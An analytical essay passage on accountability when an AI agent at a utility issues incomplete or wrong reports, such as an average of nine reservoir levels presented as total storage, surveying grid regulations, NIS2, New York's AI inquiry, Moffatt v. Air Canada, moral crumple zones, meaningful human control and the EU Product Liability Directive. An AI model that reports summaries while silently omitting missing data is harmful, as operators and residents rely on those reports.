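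The standard covers calculations as well as measurements. A company must have a way to judge the results of the analysis behind its real-time assessments, and must show that judgement to operating personnel, a term NERC extends to support staff. It must also run a monitor that reports when the alarm software has failed. The monitor can be part of the same system, but a failure that stops the alarms must not also stop the monitor. An agent that watches for critical outages could use a similar check, since silence from the agent may mean either that nothing is wrong or that the agent has stopped.

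Nobody wrote these requirements with language models in mind, and how far they apply to an agent's report depends on how staff use it. If control-room operators judge the present state of the grid from an agent's summary, the summary is arguably part of the analysis whose quality the company must show, and leaving out quality flags could put the company in breach. Genie's nightly reports on the next day's outages fall outside real-time assessment. A company could also keep every required flag on a screen while its staff read an unflagged summary beside it, in which case the standard would protect only those who still looked at the screen.

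A companion standard, TOP-003, governs the data that grid companies must specify and collect. ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP Monthly Update Letter May 2026* (2026) lists 1 October 2026 as the effective date of the standard's seventh version. NERC had already asked FERC to approve an eighth, according to a February notice in the Federal Register (2026). The audit worksheets for such standards describe suitable evidence but do not require any particular kind, so a company has some freedom in how it proves that its data checks work.

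The maximum penalty under the Federal Power Act is $1,584,648 per violation per day, according to *Civil Monetary Penalty Inflation Adjustment* in the eCFR, a continuously updated but unofficial online edition of the federal rules. Actual penalties can be far smaller. In *FERC Upholds $150K Penalty for Facility Misratings*, Mann (2025) reported a $150,000 penalty for wrong ratings of grid equipment, less than a tenth of the maximum for one day.

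The penalty scheme also deals mainly with procedures. In the severity table of NERC's *TOP-010-1*, as British Columbia adopted it, a data-quality procedure that lacks one of its three required elements is a moderate violation. One wrong average would probably not be a violation if the company had a sound procedure and followed it. FERC took these requirements more seriously than NERC had at first, and made NERC revise its original "medium" risk rating for them, according to NERC's *Revisions to the Violation Risk Factors for Reliability Standards IRO-018-1 and TOP-010-1*.

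A comparable federal rule requires American gas pipeline companies to check control-room displays against field equipment when they make changes that affect safety, and to look every month for safety-related points that have stopped updating or have carried a manual value for too long. Water companies that serve more than 3,300 people must assess risks to their electronic systems, but no similar federal rule governs the quality of their on-screen readings. The reservoir example therefore comes from the sector with the weakest rules of this kind.

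### Directors, licence holders and a law about control

The EU's NIS2 directive, a 2022 cybersecurity law that covers electricity, gas, drinking water and waste water, puts part of the duty on a company's top management. The management body must approve and oversee the company's measures for managing risks to network and information systems, and its members must take training. National law must allow them to be held liable if the company breaks the rules on these measures. The measures must cover the supply chain, including the weaknesses of each direct supplier. For the most important companies, national law must set the maximum fine at no less than €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

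NIS2 covers accidents as well as attacks. If a software update strips the time stamps from readings, the company has lost some of the integrity of its data, and its directors should have overseen measures against that. The directive applies less clearly if the data is intact but the agent averages only nine of the twelve reservoirs. A regulator could argue that the agent is an information system and has produced corrupted information, but the directive was written to protect the security of systems, and a poor summary is not obviously a security failure.

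Ofgem, the energy regulator for Great Britain, published *Ethical AI use in the energy sector* in May 2025. The guidance advises energy companies to set up clear governance, assess risks in proportion to how the AI is used, and make sure staff have the skills to understand the tools they use. It adds no new legal obligations, but a company that ignored the guidance would find it harder to explain a failure. A company's enforceable duties remain in its licence and existing law, and Ofgem can fine it up to 10% of turnover for breaking a licence condition.

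The principle is strictest in nuclear power. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, an international treaty, gives prime responsibility for a plant's safety to the holder of its licence. Treaties on nuclear liability go further and generally make the licence holder alone pay for nuclear damage, even if a supplier's defective part caused it. Victims then don't have to work out which of hundreds of suppliers was at fault. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission can also fine licence holders up to $372,240 per violation per day, a maximum it left unchanged for 2026, according to the Federal Register. Few people propose such strict rules for a water company's reporting software, but the nuclear industry shows that a regulator can put the whole burden on one party and still have a working supply chain.

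Montana passed the Right to Compute Act in 2025 mainly to protect the private use of computers from regulation, but the act also requires anyone who deploys a critical AI system that controls critical infrastructure "in whole or in part" to have a risk management policy. The policy must take account of a recognised framework, such as the one from the US standards agency NIST.

That requirement probably doesn't cover a read-only agent, even one that gives a Montana utility's staff a faulty summary every night, because the agent operates no equipment. A lawyer could argue that the agent is partly in control if staff routinely do what its reports imply. That argument is stronger for an agent that recommends actions than for one that gives average storage, but in both cases it stretches the meaning of "controls".

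### What nine security agencies advise

CISA and ASD's ACSC wrote their December 2025 guidance with seven other agencies, including the FBI and the British, German and Canadian cybersecurity centres. The guidance is the most detailed official account of what a utility should do before and after it connects AI to its systems. Almost all of the advice is for the companies that own and run infrastructure. Even the advice about suppliers is mostly about what the utility should demand from them. The table lists some of the advice alongside what a water company might do about its reservoir agent.

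| Advice from CISA and ASD's ACSC | What a water company might do |
|---|---|
| Keep an inventory of AI components and of anything that relies on them | List the agent, the nightly report and the pump schedule that staff base on it |
| Log inputs and outputs, under an identity that belongs only to the AI | Store the nine levels the agent read, their times and the sentence it wrote |
| Set thresholds for going back to systems without AI | Stop reporting an average when any level is more than 15 minutes old |
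| Plan how to bypass or replace the AI when it fails | Keep the SCADA screen with all twelve levels, and practise using it |
| Train staff to check AI output against other sensors | Compare the reported level with the flow in and out, or send someone to look |
| Have suppliers disclose signs that the AI can give improper advice | Require a warning if the agent mistakes setpoints for levels at another customer |

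In their advice on suppliers, CISA and ASD's ACSC tell utilities to find out how a product uses AI, where its model runs, and whether it can work without a constant internet connection. They also tell utilities to keep the ability to turn off AI features and to have a policy on whether the supplier may train models on the utility's data. On this view, a utility that signs a contract without these terms has made a choice it can be held accountable for.

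To address missed and false alarms, the agencies recommend that utilities know in which conditions a system fails and compare its false positives with how often real problems occur. Suppose an agent checks 1,000 readings a night, of which five are faulty. If it catches four of the five and wrongly flags 1% of the sound readings, it produces about fourteen alerts, ten of them false. A supplier could truthfully describe this agent as 99% accurate. Only a utility that knows how rare real faults are on its network can work out that most of the alerts will be false.

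The agencies' warning against letting language models make safety decisions covers only physical safety, such as preventing injuries and damage to equipment, and an agent that reports average storage doesn't formally decide anything. But their concern about false information applies just as much to a summary. A utility evidently still has to supervise a system with read-only access. One of the agencies' examples is a read-only tool that recommends maintenance, and they want it to have a full audit trail, live monitoring and regular attempts to break it.

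CISA and ASD's ACSC write that "humans are responsible for functional safety", and they advise utilities to define the roles of data owners, model developers and users in advance to prevent confusion after an incident. But they don't say how to divide those roles, and following the advice is voluntary. It may still matter later if a regulator or court uses the guidance, which nine government agencies published, to judge what a careful utility would have done.

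### New York asks its utilities what they use

On 17 September 2026 the New York Public Service Commission opened an inquiry into how the state's gas, water and electric utilities use AI, as Walton reported. The commission ordered them to file "a complete inventory" of their AI uses and disclose their AI policies and procedures, according to Utility Dive (2026). It will judge those procedures against commonly accepted frameworks for governing AI. The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026) adds that utilities must report twice a year and state what kind of model they use, such as classical machine learning or generative AI. The first filings were due within 60 days, by mid-November.

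The commission listed hallucinations, misconfiguration and "functional brittleness" among the weaknesses of AI systems, and warned that they could harm the safety and reliability of critical infrastructure. It also admitted that the extent of AI use in the state's utilities "remains unclear". Dennis DiBari of the Department of Public Service, the commission's staff agency, described AI in critical infrastructure as a threat that did not exist a few years ago. National Grid said it would provide the inventory. Con Edison told Utility Dive that it uses AI for customer service, inspections and finding equipment problems early.

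Whether every aggregating agent belongs in the inventory depends on the order's definition, which covers machine-based systems that make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". A utility might argue that an agent which only summarises readings does none of these, much as Genie's developers say it doesn't really make predictions. That argument is weak if the agent also chooses which outages to flag, since that amounts to recommending where to look. Either way, New York's definition is much wider than Montana's test of control.

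An inventory won't correct a wrong average, and the duties reported in the press are to file and disclose, with no limit on how often an agent may be wrong. But a utility that has listed an agent and described its checks can't claim after an accident that the agent was one department's informal experiment. A utility that left the agent out could face a penalty. State law already allows up to $100,000 for each offence when a utility knowingly disobeys a commission order, and counts each day of a continuing violation separately. A bill before the New York State Legislature would remove that cap and let the commission set the amount.

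Arizona began more gently. In March, the Arizona Corporation Commission's *Commissioner Lea Márquez Peterson opens formal inquiry* (2026) asked electricity and gas companies and the larger water companies to take part in a formal inquiry into their potential use of AI. Both states are still finding out what AI their utilities have, and neither has yet tested who is accountable for a particular bad report.

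### A chatbot's mistake and the company that ran it

A small Canadian case gives some idea of how a court might reason. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that a passenger could apply for the reduction up to 90 days after the ticket was issued. Air Canada's policy, explained on another page of the website that the chatbot had linked to, did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets, applied for the reduction after travelling and was refused.

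In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation over what its chatbot had told Moffatt, a customer. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's answer. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It found that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer and lost money. The tribunal awarded about C$812, including interest and fees.

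The tribunal also rejected the argument that Moffatt should have checked the linked page, since a customer has no reason to trust one part of a company's website more than another. A utility might use the same defence when the correct reading was on a neighbouring screen. The defence could work better for a utility, because control-room operators are trained professionals whose job includes comparing sources. But a utility that had told its operators to use the agent's report instead of the screen would be in much the same position as Air Canada.

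The case is only an indirect guide to utilities. The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts. Moffatt was also a customer who had read the false statement, whereas people who lose their water after a bad report have never seen it. They would have to show that the company ran the network carelessly, and the law often protects utilities from such claims. In *Strauss v. Belle Realty* (1985), a tenant had fallen on a dark staircase during the 1977 blackout. A jury in another case had already found Con Edison grossly negligent, but New York's highest court ruled that the company owed the tenant no duty because the landlord was the customer for the building's common areas.

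A utility can therefore be fully accountable to its regulator and still pay nothing to many of the people it has harmed. Supporters of the view can accept this, since their claim is about accountability, not liability.

### Can a small utility answer for a model it can't inspect?

The United States has roughly 50,000 community water systems, and most of them serve fewer than 3,300 people. A town with four employees at its waterworks has nobody who could examine a language model, and the supplier wouldn't allow it anyway. The town may have to accept the supplier's standard contract, which lets the supplier replace the model at any time. CISA and ASD's ACSC acknowledge that language models are hard to audit, and that tools for explaining them may not be good enough for industrial systems. It seems unfair to hold the town accountable for a fault it had no means of finding.

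Regulators have partly accepted the point in related areas. *The New York Public Service Commission Takes Steps*, an account of the state's draft cybersecurity rules by the law firm Hodgson Russ, notes that the commission regards cybersecurity as part of "safe and adequate service" but exempts municipal bodies and companies that generally serve fewer than 50,000 customers. NIS2 exempts most companies with fewer than 50 staff and a turnover of no more than €10 million. These exemptions spare small utilities much paperwork, but residents of small towns need accurate readings as much as anyone else.

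Supporters of the view reply that a utility can test whether a model's reports are reliable without understanding the model. It can copy a few months of old readings, delete those for three reservoirs from each night, and count how often the agent fails to mention the gap. If the agent's true rate of omission is *p*, the chance of seeing no omissions in *n* independent tests is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance at 5% gives an upper limit for *p* of roughly 3/*n*. After 100 tests with no omissions, the utility can be 95% confident that the agent fails to mention the gap less than about 3% of the time. After 300, the limit falls to about 1%. The tests need a script and a copy of the database, and the utility can repeat them whenever the supplier changes the model.

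Nuclear regulators expect something similar of their licence holders. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation wants each one to be an "intelligent customer", which doesn't have to be able to do a contractor's job but knows enough to specify what it needs, supervise the work and judge whether to accept it. For a small waterworks, this might mean one engineer who knows the twelve reservoirs well and can tell when a summary of them makes no sense. Several towns could share the cost of the tests, or a trade association could run them for its members.

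A town that can't manage even this can decline to buy the agent. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise utilities to consider whether an established technology would meet their needs before they turn to AI. Twelve levels fit on one screen, and a conventional program can average them and show a blank when a reading is missing. The objection is stronger if the town has no real choice, for example if its supplier adds an agent to software the town already uses and removes the old display.

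The reply is also weaker for rare faults. A town can learn little from a hundred tests on ordinary nights about a storm that cuts several links and changes the order in which readings arrive. A supplier with 500 customers might see the same fault in three towns in a month, while each town sees it once and takes it for a local problem. The supplier then knows something that one town could not discover, however careful it was. Fining the town may not help much either, because a municipal waterworks has no shareholders and the people who lost their water would pay the fine through their bills. Orders to fix the reporting system, or to stop using it, would hurt them less.

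A utility that accepts accountability still has to decide who will check the AI agent's reports. Tami Wilson, the chief financial officer of Santee Cooper, a state-owned power and water utility in South Carolina, told journalists that it wanted to "automate the routine" but leave accountability and risk management with human operators, Utility Dive reported. A company can satisfy its regulator with a written rule that staff must verify every report, give them too little time to do it, and then blame whoever was on shift when a report turns out to be wrong.

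## The view that the person who acts on the report answers for it

Only a utility's staff can open a valve or send out a repair crew. If a control-room operator reads that storage is at 80% and sends nobody to three reservoirs that are nearly empty, the operator has made that decision with training and authority. On this view, the operator should answer for it, even if software wrote the report.

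### Why the person on shift

American grid companies must staff their real-time desks with NERC-certified operators, and US states certify the people who run drinking-water systems. Federal rules require gas pipeline companies to define what their control-room staff may decide. People in these jobs can disregard a report, phone a colleague or call out a crew, while a read-only agent can't call out anyone.

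Aviation has the clearest rule of this kind. An American pilot in command is "directly responsible for, and is the final authority as to" the operation of the aircraft, however much of the flight the autopilot handles. The anthropologist Elish reports in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that courts have consistently upheld this rule, but objects that pilots now share control with software and still carry all the responsibility.

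Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, explains why the user of a machine is normally responsible for what it does. A manual tells the user how the machine will behave, and anyone who then switches it on accepts responsibility for the results. If you burn down your house with an ordinary candle, you are at fault, but if the candle explodes, the maker is responsible, because candles aren't supposed to explode.

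This reasoning depends on a usable specification, and no manual for a language model lists the gaps the model will fail to mention. A supplier could also make the specification almost impossible to breach by stating that reports may be incomplete and that staff must verify them. Every omission would then count as normal operation, and the user would answer for all of them.

There is also the practical argument that residents who lose their water can't question a model, but they can demand an explanation from the person who decided not to send a crew. An operator who expects to give that explanation has a reason to check the report when it arrives, whereas a fine on the company may come a year later.

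### Rules that keep a person in the loop

Lawmakers often put this view into practice by requiring a person to make the final decision. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other documents from around the world. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, as the EU's data protection law does. Fourteen emphasize human discretion, including a Canadian directive that requires a person to make the final decision in high-impact federal cases. The other seven call for "meaningful" oversight without defining it precisely, though it generally means that the overseer should understand the algorithm, weigh other information and be able to override the result. The EU's AI Act also requires human oversight of some AI used in infrastructure.

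In infrastructure, Sharma and Pursiainen would have a person approve high-consequence steps, such as restoring service, before a system carries them out. For predictive maintenance, they ask only that someone supervise and be able to step in. When an agent is read-only, staff carry out every action themselves, which seems to meet the stricter standard automatically, but they don't approve the agent's report. By the time anyone decides whether to send a crew, the agent has already left three reservoirs out of the average without needing anyone's approval.

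### When blame is fair

A rule can make someone answerable without making it fair to blame them. Matthias holds that people are responsible only if they know the particular facts and can choose freely among suitable alternatives. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, add that someone may be able to intervene in a system and still lack the information to do so well, or misjudge what the system can do. These ideas suggest that it is fair to blame a control-room operator only if the operator knew the report was wrong or likely to be wrong, had time to check it, had an independent source to check it against, and had the authority to disregard it.

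The first consideration is what the operator knew. If the reservoir report said only "Average storage is 80%", the operator had no direct sign of a fault, so blame depends on whether they should have suspected one. They might have had reason to if training had covered the agent's tendency to leave out silent stations, or if the control room had already lost two radio links that night. Without such a warning, the figure looked the same as it did on all the nights when it was right. An operator who ignored a report that read "Nine of twelve reservoirs average 80%. Three are not reporting" would have little excuse.

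Whether the operator had time to check depends on how often reports arrive. Suppose it takes 20 seconds to find and read each reservoir's level, or four minutes for all twelve. Over a twelve-hour shift, checking every report would take 48 minutes if one arrived each hour, but more than nine and a half hours if one arrived every five minutes. No operator could do that much checking and the rest of the job. A utility that bought the agent to save staff time may already have assigned the time saved to other work.

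A second screen is an independent source only if it doesn't share the fault. The SCADA display would reveal that an agent had left three reservoirs out of its average, but not that a level sensor was drifting, because the agent and the display would both show the sensor's wrong value. If the marks identifying old readings had been lost before the data reached SCADA, the display might also show the three drained reservoirs at 80%. The operator would then need a flow meter or someone to check the reservoirs in person.

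The operator may also have formal authority that is hard to use. If calling out a crew at 3 a.m. needs a manager's permission, or managers complain about every wasted trip, accepting the report is easier. Green mentions agencies that require a written justification and a supervisor's approval before staff override an algorithm. These requirements may prevent careless overrides, but they also make it harder to blame staff for following a bad recommendation.

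An operator who has only the one-line report and no reason to doubt it doesn't deserve blame for the missed reservoirs. It would be fair to blame the same operator if the shift was quiet, the SCADA screen showed three levels marked as old, and the operator had a standing instruction to compare the report with the screen. Many real cases will fall between these, and blame can be partial.

Sometimes an operator who couldn't have caught the fault at 3 a.m. is still responsible because of an earlier choice. Philosophers call this tracing, and their usual example is a drunk driver, who may be unable to drive safely by the time of the crash but chose to drink earlier. An operator who skipped the training on missing stations is in a similar position. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the idea to pilots, who should check before a flight whether the cockpit's automatic systems will let them do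 their duty. They also apply it to other people in the chain. If a manager had removed the SCADA screen to save space, responsibility would trace back to the manager.

### Three Mile Island and the moral crumple zone

In practice, people often blame the operator without asking whether these conditions held. Elish calls a person in this position a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, the nearest human absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its designers.

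Elish's main example is the accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. On 28 March 1979, one of its reactors lost the flow of water that carried heat away from its cooling system. The reactor shut itself down, and a relief valve opened to release pressure but then stuck open, letting cooling water drain out. The operators believed the system had too much water and turned off the emergency cooling. More than a third of the core melted. Two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* attributed the accident primarily to human error in a front-page headline.

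The control room instruments were misleading. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found later that year that the indicator light for the relief valve showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. An aggregating agent that mistakes a setpoint for a measured level makes the same error, because it reports what the equipment is supposed to do as if it had happened. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. A shift supervisor testified to the Commission that at least 52 alarms were lit even on ordinary days. The panel displayed pressure and temperature but did not show that the combination meant the cooling water was turning to steam. A tool that combined those readings correctly might have helped the operators, which is a fair argument for building aggregating agents.

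The operators had the power to act, since they turned off the cooling, but they had no reliable source to check against. Their training had barely covered serious accidents, so they also lacked the knowledge to doubt what they saw. Elish acknowledges that the President's Commission found systemic problems but criticises its emphasis on "human failures". This criticism seems a little harsh, because the commission concluded that the operators had turned a minor incident into a serious accident but said this was not the fundamental cause. It attributed the poor training, confusing procedures and badly designed control room to the utility, its suppliers and the federal regulator.

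Not every accident produces a moral crumple zone. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. A software error made it appear to technicians that no dose had been delivered, so they repeated the treatment. Blame went to the manufacturer. Elish points out that the technicians could not see the fault, and that by the time the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first overdose, investigators had already spent months on the causes.

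An operator similarly can't see that a reservoir is missing from a report. But a water outage is public by morning, and journalists can find out who was on shift long before anyone examines the agent's queries. If a SCADA screen was also running nearby, the operator will look more like the crew at Three Mile Island than the Therac-25 technicians.

The idea of a crumple zone can also excuse too much. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software had misclassified the pedestrian, and Uber's system had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking, yet within days the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault. Elish reasonably questions whether anyone can do the job of watching a car that nearly always drives itself. But police concluded that the safety driver had probably been streaming a television show, and she could have watched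 the road through the windscreen without relying on the software. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation, while prosecutors never charged Uber. It may have been fair to blame her but unfair that only she faced charges.

### When nobody could have known

Matthias raises a different problem, which is that sometimes it may not be fair to blame anyone. The developer of a machine that learns can't predict everything it will do, and the user can't control it well enough to take responsibility for it. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift system that adapts to the traffic in a building leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, causing a large financial loss. Neither the manufacturer nor the user chose that behaviour. Matthias calls this lack of anyone to hold responsible a responsibility gap.

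Adding a human supervisor doesn't close the responsibility gap if the machine has more information than the supervisor or works too fast to follow. Matthias considers a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places without a specialist. A specialist could verify each diagnosis, but then nobody would need the program. Control rooms have a milder form of this problem, since the agent saves the most work where staff have little time to read the original data.

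Matthias's argument is strongest for machines that keep learning while in use. A language model, however, usually stays the same until its supplier updates it, so a utility can test how it handles missing readings. Matthias doesn't accept statistics as an answer, because knowing that 97% of lifts work well doesn't tell you what a particular lift will do. That is a good reason not to blame an operator for failing to predict one bad report, but it doesn't excuse a company that knows 3% of reports fail to mention missing readings and relies on them anyway.

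Matthias also assumes that society can't do without such machines, because simpler ones can't handle the work. That may be true of sixteen lifts in a ninety-floor building, but a water company can read twelve reservoir levels without an agent. Even if no operator could have foreseen the error, the company chose to depend on a system that could make it.

### Oversight rules as a shield

Green objects to the oversight rules themselves. Most of the research Green reviews, including experiments on automation bias, suggests that people are poor at judging when to overrule an algorithm. If so, requiring a person's approval makes a faulty system look safe enough to buy. It also lets managers and vendors praise the software for good results while blaming the human reviewer for failures.

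In Detroit, police arrested an innocent man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched his face. Representatives of the three companies behind the system blamed the investigators. The police chief did too, and said that the detective and a commanding officer had faced discipline. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green argues that because the vendors and the chief had decided to put such a system into service, they were more responsible than the people who used it.

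Green finds a contradiction in a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling that let judges consider a computer's estimate of whether a defendant would reoffend. The court upheld the defendant's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the estimate. But an estimate is useful only if it sometimes changes a sentence, and when it does, it has helped to decide the case. A utility that says its agent "only advises" has the same problem.

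Most of Green's cases involve predicting what people will do, and agencies adopt the algorithms because they expect them to predict better than staff can. Checking a reported average against twelve levels on a screen is much easier. The objection is stronger for a tool like CAISO's Genie, which picks three procedures from hundreds, because a reviewer would have to read the others to find what it missed.

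Green proposes that agencies justify an algorithm in writing, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and obtain public approval before they use it. A water company could gather such evidence by planting known gaps in trial reports. If staff caught 30% of them, and the agent normally failed to mention a gap in 2% of reports, about 1.4% of reports would still mislead the staff responsible for catching these gaps.

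In *Humans in the Loop*, the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) describe a "MABA-MABA trap", named after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Regulators fall into it when they add a person to make up for an algorithm's weaknesses and overlook the new problems the combination creates. *Humans in the Loop* recommends that policymakers make clear what the person is there to do, and regulate the person and the machine as one system.

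An operator whose role is to correct errors needs the original readings and time to compare them. One who is there to keep the water flowing when the agent fails needs regular practice working without it. If the role is only to give the public someone to hold accountable, the utility needs only a name on the rota, and it has deliberately created a moral crumple zone. If the utility settles the role before the agent goes into use, staff can object if they lack what the role requires. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025), a mathematical analysis of such arrangements, supports this approach. It finds that failures are often outside the person's control, and urges lawmakers to consider how each arrangement works when they assign responsibility, to avoid "scapegoating".

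### Meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven try to close the responsibility gap without making the nearest person answer for everything. They started from autonomous weapons, over which campaigners and governments had demanded "meaningful human control" without agreeing on what it meant. They define it by two conditions, tracking and tracing, and also apply this definition to self-driving cars.

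Tracking means that a system responds to the relevant facts and to the reasons of the people it serves. The test is whether the output would have changed if the facts had been different. An agent that reports 80% when all twelve reservoirs are 80% full is correct. But if three of them have broken radios, and the agent would still report 80% with those three drained, it is tracking only the storage in the other nine. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was detecting snow in the background.

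Tracing requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do, and that the same person understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will allow for them, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The same could easily happen at a water company. The integrator knows that the agent skips stations that send no data, and expects the operator to notice. The operator expects to take the blame for a bad decision, but believes the agent would have reported any missing reservoir readings.

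Training the operator would fix this, and so would a display that shows how many stations reported. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that designers have a duty not to make such checks impossible or unduly difficult. Their account therefore supports holding the operator responsible only if others have made it possible to understand and check the agent. It also allows the responsible person to be someone other than the operator. *Humans Outside the Loop*, a law article, goes further and proposes shifting liability from the people in the loop to those outside it.

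### Giving an account without taking the blame

Matthias notes that holding someone responsible can mean expecting them to explain their intentions and beliefs, or treating them as a proper target of resentment or praise. An operator who doesn't deserve blame may still have a duty to explain what happened.

After the missed reservoirs, the company's records might show what the agent reported and when the operator opened the report, but not whether the operator had stopped checking the SCADA screen months earlier because the agent's readings had always matched it, or had doubted the figure but didn't want to wake a manager. Investigators need to hear this from the operator, who is less likely to volunteer it if doing so would probably lead to dismissal.

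American aviation encourages such accounts. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation to NASA's confidential reporting system within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension if no accident or crime was involved. A utility could offer similar protection to operators who report that they relied on a bad summary, and still discipline anyone who knowingly ignored a warning.

An explanation of one accident prevents the next only if it reaches the people who need it. Derivan, who wrote *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, was the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse, an Ohio nuclear plant. A relief valve stuck open there in September 1977, as one later did at Three Mile Island. A senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had supplied the reactor systems at both plants, noticed that the Davis-Besse operators had mistakenly turned off the emergency cooling. Thirteen months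 before the Three Mile Island accident, the engineer warned in a memo that the same mistake could cause a very serious accident elsewhere and urged the company to send operators clear instructions, but no new instructions followed.

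## The view that the supplier answers when its agent misreports

On this view, the supplier should answer for its agent's wrong or incomplete reports, much as a carmaker answers for faulty brakes. If the agent leaves stations that send no reading out of an average at one water company, it probably does so at others, and only the supplier hears from all of them. Babcock & Wilcox had the same advantage because it had supplied both Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island, and could learn from the first what might go wrong at the second. An agent's supplier can also correct the fault everywhere with one update.

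### The case for making the supplier pay

Suppose 500 water companies use the same supplier's agent, and each has a 1% chance per year of losing €100,000 because the agent failed to mention missing readings. The expected annual loss is €1,000 for each company and €500,000 for all of them together. The supplier could fix the fault for €400,000. No single company would spend that much to avoid an expected loss of €1,000 a year, even if it could change the software. A supplier that had to pay for the losses could expect to recover the cost of the fix in less than ten months.

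The supplier can also measure how often the agent fails by testing it on thousands of altered data sets. A supplier that doesn't pay for losses will still fix faults that drive customers away, such as slow reports or obvious nonsense. But it may lose few sales by leaving omissions unfixed, because customers often don't notice them. A US bill that would make AI companies liable for defective systems is meant to give them a reason to put safety first, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*.

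### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The EU has largely accepted this argument for injuries to people. Since 1985 its law has made manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they took every care, a rule known as strict liability. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, usually called the new Product Liability Directive, replaces that law for products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. It counts software as a product, whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet, and treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer.

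Products already on the market stay under the old law, but a later update or substantial modification may bring them under the new one, according to the law firm Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Many countries are also late in writing the directive into national law. In September the Drug and Device Law Blog (2026) counted three of the 27 member states as finished and twelve more with drafts. Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* that Austria's government still had no bill before parliament on 4 December. A directive can't impose duties on a private company by itself, so people in late countries may have to rely on judges to interpret existing law in line with it.

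Under the directive, a product is defective if it "does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect". An agent that reports normal storage while part of a town is about to lose its water may be defective, though one that only writes clumsy reports isn't. Courts must consider how people will foreseeably use a product and which other products they will connect it to. If the product's whole purpose is to prevent damage, as with a smoke alarm, courts must also consider any failure to do so. An agent sold to watch for critical outages comes close to that description.

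The directive's recitals, the explanatory notes before its articles, add that a product may be defective if it becomes unsafe when its internet connection fails. A court could apply the same reasoning to an agent that reports 80% when three reservoir radio links are down, even though those links aren't an internet service. The recitals also state that a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe, so a line at the foot of every report saying that it may be incomplete would not protect the supplier.

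However, one wrong report doesn't prove a defect. The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026) points out that some software errors are unavoidable and that the public can't expect absolute safety. National courts will have to decide how much safety the public can expect, and nobody yet knows whether they would tolerate one wrong average in a hundred or only one in a million.

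### Is a report a product or only information?

A supplier's best defence may be that its agent only provided information. In 2016 an Austrian newspaper recommended a horseradish remedy and mistakenly told readers to leave it on the skin for hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice was hurt. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021) held that the inaccurate article did not make the newspaper a defective product. The new directive keeps this distinction by stating in its recitals that information is not a product.

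The European Law Institute, an independent body of legal scholars, proposes a way to apply the distinction to AI. Software that only displays someone else's content would have the same protection as the newspaper, but software that generates content or selects it badly would not. In one of the institute's examples of bad selection, a system finds several versions of the horseradish recipe and shows only the one with the dangerous time.

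Under this interpretation of the directive, a reservoir agent displays wrong information when it passes on a drifting sensor's reading of 90%. It generates wrong information when it averages nine levels and presents the result as the company's storage, and it selects information badly when it omits a low-chlorine alarm. The Court of Justice has not yet ruled on this interpretation, and the institute calls some of its own proposals tentative.

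The institute also separates the supplier's product from the service a customer provides with it. If a hospital uses a cancer-detection system that misses a tumour, the system counts as a product in the patient's claim against its developer, but the hospital has provided a service. A water company that buys an agent is in the same position as the hospital, but one that builds its own may be liable as the manufacturer, because the directive covers products that companies make for their own use.

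### What the claimant has to prove

A resident who fell ill after a bad report would struggle to explain why a language model omitted three reservoirs from it. Once the resident shows that the claim is plausible, the directive lets a court order the supplier to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results, while protecting trade secrets. The court must presume that the agent was defective if the supplier fails to comply, if the agent obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use, or if it breached a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. When a case is too complex to prove in the usual way, the resident need only show that a defect, or its link to the illness, is likely. The supplier can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

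A supplier can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That would be hard to prove when an agent fails to mention missing data, since Shi and colleagues have published how often models do this.

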